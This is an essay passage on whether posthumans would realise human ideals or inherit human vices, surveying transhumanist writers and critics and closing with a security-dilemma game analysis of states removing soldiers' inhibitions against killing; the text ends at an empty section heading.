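# Whether enhanced posthumans would embody the best human ideals or reproduce the worst features of humanity

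## What posthumans are, and how values could pass to them

A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose basic capacities so far exceed ours that it is no longer clearly human. No such being exists yet. The idea comes mainly from transhumanism, a movement to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence through technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote the standard definition of "posthuman" for the World Transhumanist Association in *The Transhumanist FAQ*.

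People argue about whether posthumans are possible, whether anyone should want to become one, and what character they would have. Bostrom and other transhumanists hope that people who became posthuman would come closer to ideals they already hold but cannot now live up to. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (2010), the political scientist Daniel McIntosh expects posthumans to carry traces of us, as we carry traces of our animal ancestors, and expects rivalry to keep shaping them. Either way, there may be no chance to correct the result because of value lock-in, a state in which one set of values shapes the world for a very long time and hardly anyone can change it.

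### Posthumans, transhumans and enhancement

Bostrom defines a posthuman almost entirely by how far its abilities exceed ours. A posthuman could be a wholly artificial intelligence, an "upload" (a human mind copied onto a computer and then improved), or a biological person after many smaller changes to genes, brain and body. Several kinds could exist at once, and the word does not imply that ordinary humans have gone. Bostrom insists that becoming posthuman requires radical changes to our brains and bodies, and that a new way of thinking about ourselves is not enough. His usage differs from that of a school of critical theory whose members hold that we are already posthuman.

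The philosopher Jon Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, calls the posthuman a "murky concept". That seems fair, because the definition depends on "our current standards" of what counts as human, and nobody has said exactly where those standards stop applying.

"Transhuman" is an even vaguer term, for the stage between human and posthuman. It goes back to the futurist FM-2030, who used it as shorthand for "transitional human" and listed plastic surgery, a globetrotting life and the absence of religious belief among the signs. Bostrom doubts that a lot of plastic surgery brings anyone nearer to posthumanity. He also thinks the term is too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine and computers already qualify. A transhumanist is someone who favours humans becoming posthuman, and need not claim to be transhuman.

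Enhancement is the means of getting from one stage to the next. In everyday speech, the word means any improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that in the ethics literature it usually covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Whether an intervention counts as enhancement depends on how it is used. Ankle-strengthening surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Almost everyone calls vaccination medicine, even though it can raise a healthy person's resistance above the normal range.

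The biomedical restriction is too narrow for posthumans, since an uploaded mind has no biological body. It makes more sense to count as enhancement any technical change that raises a capacity or alters a disposition beyond what health requires. Moral enhancement aims to improve motives or moral judgement, for instance by increasing empathy or reducing aggression.

Enhancements of this sort change particular traits rather than the whole person, so they involve trade-offs. Longer life might bring prolonged frailty, and greater altruism might leave someone worse at surviving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of faster reflexes, which could help a military pilot in combat but cause errors when flying an airliner. A posthuman produced this way would be the result of many separate changes, which might not all work together.

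### Abilities and character

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) says he would like to see the limits lifted on human lifespan, intellect, bodily function, senses, mood, energy and self-control. Most of these concern what a being can do or experience, whereas character consists of a being's stable dispositions to feel and act, together with the values those dispositions express.

Bostrom's own example shows that a longer life does not by itself determine what a person becomes. If Beethoven or Goethe had lived another two centuries in good health, they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talk only about the achievements of their youth. Or they might have kept growing, as men and as artists, to a maturity we can barely picture. Bostrom thinks the second outcome is likely enough to be worth finding out about.

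The separation is not perfectly clean. According to a reference entry from the database publisher EBSCO, Bostrom sorts the basic capacities into healthspan, cognition and emotion, and extraordinary empathy would count as part of emotion. Self-control is also hard to classify, because it acts directly on character. Bostrom complains that we are so poor at shaping ourselves to fit our ideals that many people cannot even give up smoking. A being that could rewrite its own dispositions at will would have more control over its character than any human has.

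Even so, the power to become whatever one wants does not determine what one wants. A vain being could use that power to stop feeling ashamed of its vanity. Empathy, if it means skill at reading other people's feelings, is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse. On the EBSCO account, superhuman ability in a single area is enough, so a being could qualify on healthspan alone and still hold inherited grudges. Transhumanists argue that greater intelligence would tend to improve character, but that argument needs premises that are not part of the definition.

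The same caution applies to talk of a new species. Rueda describes how heritable genetic changes could accumulate until humans and their altered descendants could no longer have viable children together, and biologists would then have grounds to call them two species. This reproductive separation would be different from the appearance of a new and superior kind of moral agent, and the Stanford entry warns that people in this debate often confuse the two.

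### Four routes for values

If abilities do not settle character, something else has to. There are four ways in which values could reach a successor.

*The makers choose the values.* Bostrom writes that someone about to create a being powerful enough to take over the planet would have an obligation to make sure it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. If the being is a superintelligent machine, he says, its top goal should be friendliness to humans. On this route, a successor's values depend on what its makers want and whether they have the skill to build it in, so skilled makers with bad aims could give it bad values.

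*The makers of posthumans could pass on values without meaning to.* McIntosh imagines an army that finds a way to suppress its soldiers' inhibition against killing, because the inhibition is inconvenient in battle and soldiers who override it suffer guilt afterwards. If the alteration were heritable, those soldiers would have children who lacked the inhibition from birth, even though the army never intended this. McIntosh admits that this is speculation, but it requires little more than an unlucky side effect, and side effects are common.

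*A posthuman could learn its values through upbringing or training.* Humans have always passed on many of their values this way, and Bostrom counts education and cultural refinement among the traditional means of improving human nature. He wants people to start now to develop moral sentiments broad enough to include minds unlike our own, before humanity begins to split into different kinds of beings. An enhanced child raised among people with such sentiments might well absorb them, however its genes had been changed, but it might also reject them. Bostrom claims, without testing it, that our present biology limits what education and moral self-scrutiny can achieve. It is hard to say what the limit would be for a pupil much cleverer than its teachers.

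*Competition keeps some variants and removes others.* Suppose that some groups make themselves gentler and others do not. McIntosh compares them to sheep and wolves, and says that the wolves will rule. This could happen even if nobody wanted a fierce world, as long as groups differ and the fiercer ones win more often or leave more successors. The argument is weakest in assuming that they would, because McIntosh offers an image here and no model, and gentle groups may be able to band together against a fierce one.

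In practice these routes would overlap. McIntosh's army makes a deliberate choice, the soldiers' children inherit the consequence, and if the army wins its wars, rival armies have a reason to copy it. Competition also selects among the values that design, accident and upbringing produce. A maker who builds a kind successor has therefore solved only part of the problem, because the kindness still has to survive among rivals.

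### By whose standard

Humanity's "best ideals" and "worst features" are harder to list than they sound. Bostrom makes an attempt by distinguishing "human" from "humane", noting that Hitler was a human monster, while Gandhi is famous for having been remarkably humane. He counts empathy, a sense of fairness, compassion, curiosity and the wish to be a better person as good, and tribalism as bad, which few people would dispute.

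Some traits contribute to both the best and the worst of human behavior. Loyalty holds families and friendships together but also sustains tribalism, so increasing it across a whole population would presumably increase both devotion and feuding. Ambition drives both vaccine researchers and warlords. Honesty has a similar problem because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an intervention that makes people more likely to tell the truth also makes them less likely to lie when lying is more virtuous. One example is lying to a death squad to protect a fugitive. Any moral enhancement therefore risks making people act less morally in some situations.

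Philosophers disagree about what counts as moral improvement. Mark Rowlands, whose work the Stanford entry draws on, contrasts three traditions. A Kantian would want people to be better at examining their motives and acting on principles that could hold for everyone. An Aristotelian would want practical wisdom, and a Humean would want a greater capacity for sympathy. A drug that made people more sympathetic but no more principled would succeed by the Humean standard and quite possibly fail by the Kantian one. Thomas Douglas avoids this disagreement by starting from specific failings that hardly anyone defends, such as impulsive aggression or a strong aversion to certain racial groups, though this approach works only as long as people agree about those failings.

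Different societies may not agree for long on which enhancements are improvements. McIntosh argues that a fundamentalist society would not encourage the same enhancements as a liberal one, and that a dictator would not design the same improvements for his subjects as they would choose for themselves. There is already some evidence that local values influence such choices. Where parents have been able to choose a baby's sex, which is about the simplest choice they could have, local custom and state policy have shifted the population's sex ratio. Even within one society, a general would see a weaker inhibition against killing as progress, while nearly everyone else would see it as the loss of something precious.

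The transhumanist answer is to let individuals decide. On this view, a change improves the human condition if it gives people more opportunity to shape themselves and their lives according to their informed wishes, and competent adults are usually the best judges of what is good for them. Bostrom cites the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust central plans for better people, and history supports him. But the standard does not require those wishes to be kind. It is also little help with a being that does not exist yet, because such a being has no wishes to consult and its makers have to use their own. And it is a liberal standard, so McIntosh's fundamentalist society would reject it.

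Posthumans might also claim the right to judge. Bostrom tries to close the gap between their values and ours with a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's account, a person's values are exactly the things the person would want to desire if they knew those things perfectly and thought about them with full clarity. A posthuman good could therefore already be one of our values, even though we cannot yet appreciate it.

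Rueda is not persuaded, and he uses Bostrom's own comparison against him. If posthumans would differ from us roughly as we differ from chimpanzees, we cannot know what they would come to value. Rueda quotes Anders Sandberg's suggestion that they may mostly value "things we are unable to care about". Rueda calls this the alignment problem and takes it as a reason for caution about planning posthuman lives at all.

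A posthuman could therefore be admirable by its own standards and dreadful by ours. But Bostrom's hopes and McIntosh's fears concern human ideals and human failings, so we have to judge posthumans by a human standard, even though people disagree about its details. The safest judgments are those on which Kantians, Aristotelians and Humeans would mostly agree. Cruelty, the urge to dominate and indifference to outsiders are failings on nearly any account, and compassion and fairness are ideals. Whether loyalty or ambition counts as an ideal or a failing depends on what the posthuman is loyal to or ambitious for.

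## The argument that abler minds would be better ones

Transhumanists who expect posthumans to be better than us start from a view about why people behave badly, and they blame our limits more than our wickedness. No single author sets the argument out in full, but their writings supply its four steps:

1. Many human failings come from ignorance, short lives, scarcity and drives that evolved for a harsher world.
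2. Technology can relieve all of these.
3. Beings free of them would understand better what is good.
4. Such beings would act on what they understood.

Hardship and ignorance do cause a good deal of ordinary wrongdoing. People who have enough to eat seldom fight over food, and a slave-owner who believed that slaves felt less pain than he did was wrong about a fact. But plenty of healthy, rich and well-educated people have done monstrous things, so removing hardship and ignorance cannot be enough to make people good. Most of the dispute is about whether understanding what is good leads people to do it.

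### Bostrom's three essays

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that philosophers may have failed to settle the big questions because human brains are not capable enough. If ethics is one of those questions, a more intelligent being might make progress where we have not. But he does not expect the transition to posthumanity to go well automatically. He warns that people could misuse the technologies involved, even causing extinction, and he makes global security a non-negotiable condition of the transhumanist project. He also wants everyone to have the chance to become posthuman, since he would regard a posthuman elite as a poor result.

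*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers critics who fear that enhancement would degrade us. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as the moral status that all persons share equally from dignity as a nobility of character that some people have more of than others. He thinks posthumans could have both without taking either away from ordinary humans. He also rejects human nature as a moral standard, because murder and racism come as naturally to our species as kindness does. His argument allows that posthumans could be nobler than any human, but gives no reason to expect that they would be.

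Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, comes closest to describing a posthuman's character. He asks readers to imagine their own transformation. At first their memory and concentration improve, they swap television for a jazz band, and they help to set up a group that campaigns for political prisoners. They feel more warmth towards the people they love, but can still get angry when it is justified. By their 170th birthday they are inventing new art forms, helping anyone who suffers misfortune and working to reduce the suffering of wild animals. The picture is attractive, but Bostrom wrote the compassion into the story without explaining there why a better memory should lead to human rights work rather than, say, more successful fraud.

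Bostrom defines an emotional enhancement as a change that makes someone's emotional character "more excellent", and he allows for many kinds of excellence. A drug that made people colder would therefore not qualify, even if it were sold as an emotional enhancement. Emotional enhancement thus improves character by definition, but we still do not know whether people who tried to enhance themselves would achieve it.

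Bostrom's evidence that gaining more of a capacity would be worthwhile comes largely from people who already have a lot of it. Most very old people want to go on living if their health is fair, and he suspects, from anecdote and observation, that gifted musicians are keener than others to become more musical. He claims the same pattern holds for health and cognition. For emotion, he points out that many people work hard to overcome hatred or to respond more sensitively to others. But the people who most need to become kinder may be the least interested in doing so.

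The essay's claim is also narrower than its vignette suggests. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good for the beings who live them, though he accepts that others could be wretched. He explicitly sets aside what posthumans might do to society, so his argument does not rule out a posthuman tyrant who enjoys life immensely.

### Drives that might not outlast biology

Some writers think the nastier human motives would fade because the conditions that produced them would disappear. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) propose a mechanism for this in *A World of Views*. Any evolutionary process needs variation, selection and a way to preserve what is selected, and they argue that selection sets the direction. Scarcity is a powerful selector because people who handle it badly do not survive. When technology removes a constraint, it opens what they call a "choice zone", where the options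 make no noticeable difference to survival. People then choose for other reasons, such as taste or self-expression. As they influence one another, their preferences become new selectors and start to direct society in place of the old ones.

Veitas and Weinbaum give the example of clothing, which became a way to express character, occupation, values and social standing once almost anyone could stay warm. They expect abundance to change much of life in the same way, until people no longer have to compete over limited resources and new motives replace fear and aggression. This would require only enough abundance that aggressive competition no longer made economic or political sense.

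Clothing is a weak example of how abundance would end competition, because people who have never been cold still compete fiercely over what they wear. Clothes show rank, and making more of them cannot make everyone the best dressed. Abundance ends the struggle for things that factories can mass-produce, but the struggle for status remains, and people perhaps have more time for it.

Veitas and Weinbaum admit that human psychology strongly resists change. They quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought people would dread an age of leisure after training for so long "to strive and not to enjoy". They answer that abundance is partly a state of mind in which fear and aggression have already given way. But if abundance by definition includes that change, it cannot explain why the change happens.

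The astronomer Milan Ćirković applies a similar argument to conquest. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) accuses transhumanists of inconsistency. They explain human expansion by natural selection, which favoured creatures that filled every available niche and left many offspring, yet they assume that posthumans will colonise the galaxy for the same reasons. A society of uploads would have no genes to pass on, no kin to favour and no biological rivals to crowd out. Ćirković compares two simplified futures. In the "Empire-State", a civilisation spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources. In the "City-State", it stays compact and uses its resources efficiently, partly because communication delays make computation inefficient across a sprawling civilisation. He thinks the City-State is more likely once minds are no longer biological. He argues that its inhabitants would still watch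 the galaxy closely, as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad.

Ćirković makes a good case that the drive to expand would lose its function, but it is less clear that the drive itself would disappear. People still crave sugar where food is plentiful, and an upload would begin as a copy of a human brain, including its ambitions. If minds were easy to copy, those that most liked copying themselves could also gain an advantage, a possibility Bostrom discussed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

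Ćirković's argument also applies to motives worth keeping. He lists the protection of infants among the biological imperatives that would become marginal, alongside the urge to leave many descendants. If posthumans would drop the motives that natural selection gave us, they might lose tenderness as well as the drive to conquer. Anyone who makes a hopeful version of the argument has to explain why the bad drives would lapse and the good ones survive, since the end of biology alone gives no reason to expect that.

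### Understanding the good and caring about it

Even if posthumans shed their ignorance and fears, the hopeful argument still assumes that they would do what they saw to be good. Socrates is supposed to have held a version of this idea, that nobody knowingly does wrong.

The main reason for doubt is that intelligence is distinct from final goals. Intelligence, in this sense, is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, while a final goal is something a being wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom himself argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He was writing about artificial minds, but the point applies to minds in general. Better reasoning corrects a being's beliefs and the plans that depend on them. If someone wants wealth only because he thinks it will make him happy, evidence that it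 won't may change his mind, but the same evidence gives him no reason to stop if he wants wealth for its own sake.

A posthuman might understand cruelty perfectly and not mind it. It could model another mind well enough to know exactly what a burn will feel like to the victim, how long the fear will last and how the victim's children will remember it. It might have been healthy for centuries, lack nothing and never lose its temper, yet still hurt people because it is studying pain and needs subjects. None of the burdens in the hopeful argument would explain its conduct, because technology would already have removed them all.

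One response is that this being does not really understand cruelty, since anyone who did would recoil from it. This preserves the link between understanding and goodness by making revulsion part of understanding. But then better reasoning would no longer guarantee better understanding, and someone would have to instill the revulsion separately.

If the being lacks experience of its victim's pain, it could copy that pain into its own mind. Most humans who did that would surely stop hurting the victim, but this being might learn only that pain is awful for whoever is in it, which it already knew. David Lewis's theory, which Bostrom uses to connect posthuman values with ours, does not help much. On that theory, if the being knows the pain perfectly, thinks clearly and still has no wish to care, then sparing its victims is not one of its values.

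A Kantian might insist that reason itself forbids using people in this way. If so, the being is making a mistake, but the mistake does it no harm and it has no desire to correct it. Fear of punishment might restrain it among equals, but not when its victims are too weak to retaliate. Bostrom could correctly say that it lacks posthuman emotional capacity, because he includes in that capacity an appropriate response to other people. But his definition of a posthuman requires only one greatly enhanced capacity, so this being qualifies by its intellect.

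Intelligence can still improve character. Someone who already cares a little about strangers can come to care much more by learning what they suffer. Posthumans descended from us would probably start with some sympathy, so the hopeful argument is more convincing about them than about minds in general. It still depends on how much sympathy they start with and whether they keep it.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask whether whole societies in an advanced future would come to agree on the right values and pursue them. The agreement would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating, and they doubt it would be all three. People with different moral outlooks can agree today partly because almost everyone needs the same means, such as health, wealth and peace. Vast resources would expose their differences. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters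 might want to fill the universe with blissful simple minds, while others would regard that as a colossal waste.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons for doubt whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people might discover them and still prefer to do something else, especially if the truths were strange or demanding. If there are none, and what is right for each person depends on where their own reflection would lead, people who start from different values have no strong reason to reach the same conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains between those who want to do good and those who want other things. Such bargains would be a much more modest achievement than a world of wise and benevolent posthumans, and they would need institutions as well as intelligence.

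### Human goodness and human limits

The political theorist Charles Rubin (2008) doubts that human virtues can be detached from the human condition. In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, he objects to the way *The Transhumanist FAQ* separates being humane from being human. Compassion matters to us, he says, because we live in separate bodies and can suffer. We admire the wish to be a better person because becoming better is hard and requires us to fight our own passions. If a being could buy such traits as upgrades, they might not be virtues at all.

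Bostrom replies that posthumans could still be vulnerable and dependent. He also compares enhanced capacities to health, whose value, unlike that of an Olympic medal, does not depend on how someone came by it. I think most patients would agree with him about kindness, because a nurse whose patience comes easily helps them as much as one who struggles for it.

Rubin has a better point about control. James Hughes, a transhumanist like Bostrom, imagined people turning benevolence on and off, as one of several moral programmes they could run. Rubin asks what disposition would govern that choice. A conscience that a person can suspend at will is weaker than one she can't. Bostrom recognises a version of this problem when he notes that nobody can have both the power to break any habit easily and habits that are hard to break. As a compromise, he proposes making it easy to lose the habits we never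 chose and letting us decide how firmly to fix the others. A person could then fix her kindness in place, but she would already have to be kind enough to want to.

Even sincerely benevolent posthumans might not reassure us, because we would find it hard to tell their help from an invasion. The transhumanist David Pearce wants to abolish suffering throughout nature, and he argues that beings with the power to do so should also find and end suffering elsewhere in the cosmos. Rubin imagines a fleet arriving on Earth on such a mission, to rebuild our minds and our ecology. Pearce would treat our alarm as one more symptom of the bad condition in which evolution left us, and he may be right.

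Rubin's wider complaint is that transhumanists ask for faith, because they recommend a future whose values they say we cannot yet grasp. Bostrom answers a similar worry with a story about a tribe in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains and lakes stretching to the horizon, and reasons that such a large territory probably contains great riches. By the same reasoning, it probably also contains worse dangers than the valley. The territory's size is a reason to explore it carefully and gradually, roughly as Bostrom recommends, but it doesn't suggest that most of what explorers find will be good.

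The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in his essay *Transhumanism* (2004), objects that our good traits are linked to our bad ones, so someone who removed the bad might lose the good as well. He says we could not defend ourselves without aggression and would never feel love without jealousy. Transhumanists can reply that we could adjust such traits without abolishing them, as in Bostrom's vignette, where the enhanced person still gets angry for good reasons. Fukuyama's claim is empirical, and it may hold for some pairs of traits but not others. Plenty of people love deeply without much jealousy. But nobody knows enough about the brain to say which traits can safely be separated.

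The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. People who radically enhanced themselves could therefore lose what they now have good reason to care about, even if they were delighted with the result.

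Bostrom had already answered a similar argument, that becoming posthuman would do a human no more good than becoming a rhododendron would do a clover. He says that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, and that they can come to care about new things without disaster. Children grow into adults with very different concerns, and nobody thinks they should stay infants. He adds that people could make the change gradually and freely, keeping their memories, their friends and many of their basic desires.

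The comparison with growing up is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all deep change is bad. It is less reassuring about character, because children grow up among adults who mostly love them and can show them what adult life is like. The first posthumans would have no such elders. Bostrom's conditions would help, but a person who kept her basic desires would also keep some bad ones.

### Equality before the law

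The law might protect everyone else if posthumans were unkind. Fukuyama, however, fears that equality would be the first thing lost to transhumanism. He thinks equal rights rest on the belief that we share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence, and he asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those they left behind.

Ronald Bailey, a science journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied in *Transhumanism: The Most Dangerous Idea?* (2004) that political equality has never depended on biology. Slavery and aristocratic rule flourished when everybody was unenhanced. Where they ended, it was because of liberal principles, above all tolerance for people who look and live differently. Posthumans would still be moral beings who could answer for their actions, so Bailey sees no reason why the same principles should not cover both them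 and us.

Bailey's history shows that biological similarity does not guarantee equality, but not that equality could survive without that similarity. Bostrom's FAQ offers the analogy that the tallest nine-tenths of a population could enslave the shortest tenth but do not. Rubin finds this a strange comfort, since height already brings advantages and some parents give their children growth hormone to secure those advantages. The gaps that transhumanists hope for would be far larger than differences in height.

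Bostrom also argues, in his essay on dignity, that Western societies have gradually extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and could extend it again to posthumans. This is a reason to expect humans to recognise the moral status of posthumans, but humans would be the weaker party and would need posthumans to recognise theirs.

In *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, Porter (2017) tests this argument against the philosopher Joseph Vukov's definition of a person as a being that belongs to a natural kind that normally has some advanced cognitive capacity. The definition covers cognitively impaired humans and could include other species and intelligent machines. But Vukov does not specify the capacity, and Porter points out that posthumans might have their own idea of what counts as advanced. Bostrom has compared the gap between a superintelligent machine and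 a human to that between a human and a beetle. If posthumans were that much more intelligent than us, Porter sees no reason in principle why they would have to count us as persons.

Posthumans could choose to protect anyone who can make and keep a promise, which would include us. Bailey's liberal principles would give them a good reason to do so. But those principles protect us only if posthumans accept them or someone can enforce them, and our courts would have little power over beings whose abilities exceeded ours as much as ours exceed a beetle's.

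## The argument that rivalry would shape posthuman character

Even kind posthumans would belong to states, firms and other groups that compete with one another, and McIntosh argues that this competition would do much to shape what they became. He approaches the subject from international politics and complains that transhumanists worry about accidents and runaway technology but rarely ask whether choices that are rational for each state could be catastrophic for all of them.

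### From advantage to wolves

The argument starts with the advantage that enhancement could give one country over another. Its soldiers could recover faster from wounds and its workers could produce more. McIntosh admits that early adopters pay more and that latecomers can erode their lead, but a government that fears attack may not want to wait. Consumer demand adds to the pressure, because people enjoy escaping old limitations and a drug company that refused to sell enhancements would lose business to one that agreed. Parents would feel similar pressure to enhance their children.

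Governments also cannot be sure what their rivals are doing in their laboratories, or what they will do in ten years. Each therefore has reason to prepare for the worst and to match a rival's programme before it has proof that the programme exists. McIntosh thinks regulation is virtually certain to fail, because inspectors could not easily check compliance and the technology would spread to small groups and individuals. He expects some countries to become havens for enhancement, as some are now tax havens. Where governments banned it, he expects the trade to go underground, as the drug trade did during the American war on drugs.

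This argument shows only that posthumans would be powerful, and they could still be good. Their character would depend on which dispositions groups choose to enhance. Some groups might see value in becoming more cooperative, more empathetic or less aggressive. But McIntosh says that unless they can trust everyone else to do the same, groups that choose differently will have an advantage. He compares the two kinds of group to sheep and wolves. The wolves rule because of this advantage, and those who are already wolves are unlikely to volunteer to change. He doesn't think anyone could tame them by force either, because the "zookeepers" would also be imperfect and would probably compete with one another.

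McIntosh concludes that posthumans will carry traces of us and that their politics will still revolve around security. This combines a claim about inheritance with a claim about circumstances. He also writes that the danger lies in competition itself, so nobody can edit it out of the human genome. If so, the inherited traces hardly matter, since even saints would have to arm themselves against neighbours they could not trust. But if inherited fear and aggression cause much of the rivalry, moral enhancement might reduce it. The claim about circumstances is the one to test, because his pessimism about moral enhancement rests mainly on it.

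Rivalry need not reward cruelty. McIntosh speculates about future wars in which each side tries to outthink the other and the victims of a successful attack never learn that they have lost. Cunning and suspicion would be more useful in such a war than bloodlust. He also fears that competing groups would divide their own members into genetically specialised types, each suited to different work. Such a society might have tender nurses and merciless soldiers. It would then matter a great deal which type gave the orders, and it would make little sense to ask whether its people were better or worse than us on average.

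### Soldiers without the inhibition against killing

McIntosh's example of an army that mutes its soldiers' inhibition against killing draws on the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who described a biological "filter" that inhibits people from killing and a cultural one that commands them to kill the enemy. Military indoctrination lays the second over the first without erasing it, and the conflict between them causes the soldier's guilt, particularly when he meets an enemy face to face. McIntosh can therefore offer a humane reason for muting the biological filter, since doing so might benefit the soldier as well as the state, and a doctor who had spent years treating guilt-stricken veterans might well support it.

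The treatment is meant to spare soldiers some guilt, but its consequences depend on whether doctors can reverse it. If they can, the soldier goes home with his inhibition restored and has to live with the memory of what he was willing to do without it. If they cannot, the army eventually discharges people who may be a danger to everyone around them. In that case, or if the soldiers could pass the change on to their children, McIntosh says the logical response would be never to release the soldiers, or to make sure that they could not have children.

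The heritable case would be hard to bring about. As McIntosh explains earlier in his paper, children can inherit changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos, but not changes to ordinary body cells. A pill that reduced a recruit's inhibition would not normally affect his children's. The army would have to alter embryos and wait about eighteen years for them to grow up, or its treatment would have to accidentally alter recruits' eggs or sperm. Such an accident is possible, but most side effects do not alter eggs or sperm.

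Reversible treatment is more plausible, and it would affect posthuman character less. An army could switch the inhibition off for a campaign and on again afterwards. Its soldiers would do terrible things, but the next generation would start with the same inhibition as ours. Rivalry would change people's behavior in war without permanently changing their character, at least until some government decided that switching the inhibition back on was too risky.

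### A game between two states

The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the security dilemma its name. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Even if none of them wants conquest, each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others less safe, so they gather power too. Herz thought this had happened wherever such groups had existed.

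In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explains why the problem is worse between states than between householders. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that large also threatened other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. Jervis uses two simple games to show when states in this position can still cooperate.

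Suppose two states each decide whether to leave their soldiers' inhibitions alone (restraint) or remove them (ruthlessness). The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice. The numbers are invented and illustrate only an order of preference.

| Own choice | Other state restrained | Other state ruthless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restrained | 4 | 1 |
| Ruthless | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best if both show restraint. This is the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase the rabbit himself.

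Let *p* be the probability that the other state will show restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Ruthlessness has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than one half. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from ruthlessness, so it leaves its soldiers' inhibitions in place. At 40 per cent, it expects 2.2 and 2.4, so it removes them. Two governments that would both much prefer mutual restraint could therefore both choose ruthlessness because each was a little too suspicious of the other.

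How much trust a state needs depends on what happens if that trust is misplaced. If lone restraint meant annihilation, we might replace the 1 with −7, and restraint would be the better choice only above a probability of nine-tenths. If it meant a minor setback worth 1.5, one-third would be enough. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. He also thinks states can withstand more exploitation than individuals can, and quotes Adam Smith: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A large country that would survive a surprise attack can afford to wait and see what its rivals do.

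If the payoff for being ruthless towards a restrained neighbour rises from 3 to 5, ruthlessness is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than restraint. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because each state does better by removing its soldiers' inhibitions even if it is certain that the other will not. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

Restraint can survive even here if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to show restraint until the other breaks the agreement, and to be ruthless from then on. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the threat works only if the victim discovers the cheating and survives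 it.

McIntosh's paper includes both Stag Hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas but does not distinguish between them. He describes groups that might choose empathy if they could trust everyone else, and governments that develop enhancements for fear of a nasty surprise. Both are in a Stag Hunt. He also describes firms that gain customers from more scrupulous competitors. These firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as is any group that would exploit a gentler neighbour even when it could have peace. A state that simply wants to conquer faces no dilemma itself, but it creates one for its neighbours.

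Rivals can solve a Stag Hunt by reassuring each other, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma someone has to change the payoffs or punish cheating later. McIntosh is close to certain that regulation will fail, which makes sense only if most of the contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cheats can hide. He gives decent reasons to think this is true of stamina and productivity, which nearly any army or employer would want, but much less reason to think it is true of ruthlessness.

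### Whether ruthlessness wins wars

Raising the 3 to a 5 assumes that a state with merciless soldiers would gain a lot by attacking a gentle one. McIntosh presents no evidence from actual wars that it would. The historical record is mixed, and much depends on the weapons.

According to Jervis, most European decision makers in 1914 expected a short, profitable war in which the attacker would have the advantage. Trenches and machine guns instead favored the defender, and the armies took heavy losses for years without a decisive result. Soldiers with no qualms about killing would have been killed by the same machine guns. Hesitation is far more dangerous when the attacker does have the advantage, because a successful first strike can end the war, and even states content with what they have may need to strike first. McIntosh's wolves would do best in those conditions.

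Scruples certainly limit an army in some ways. Jervis suggests that an army convinced that only defensive wars are just would fight less effectively in a war of conquest, if it fought at all. But a country that doesn't want to conquer anyone loses little by this, and the same soldiers might fight very hard at home. Guerrillas often depend on help from civilians, who are most likely to give it against a foreign invader. McIntosh's sheep analogy is misleading here, because a people reluctant to attack others can still be able to defend itself.

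A ruthless state might also unite its neighbours against it. Jervis observes that fear holds coalitions together better than the hope of gain, and that a single dominant country, such as Napoleon's France or Hitler's Germany, has usually led the major campaigns of expansion. Both countries overran much of Europe and then lost to alliances. Jervis cautions that defensive alliances are hard to maintain, and three collapsed before one defeated Napoleon. So a ruthless state could do well for years, and might conquer a small neighbour, before its enemies united.

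Soldiers also need more than a willingness to kill. They have to obey orders, protect their comrades and accept surrenders, since enemies who expect to be killed if they surrender have little reason to stop fighting. Someone with no inhibition against killing might also kill an unpopular officer. Conflict may strengthen cooperation within a group while hardening its members against outsiders. If so, rivalry would favour soldiers who were loyal to their own side and pitiless towards everyone else, a discouraging combination already familiar in humans.

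### Telling protection from preparation for attack

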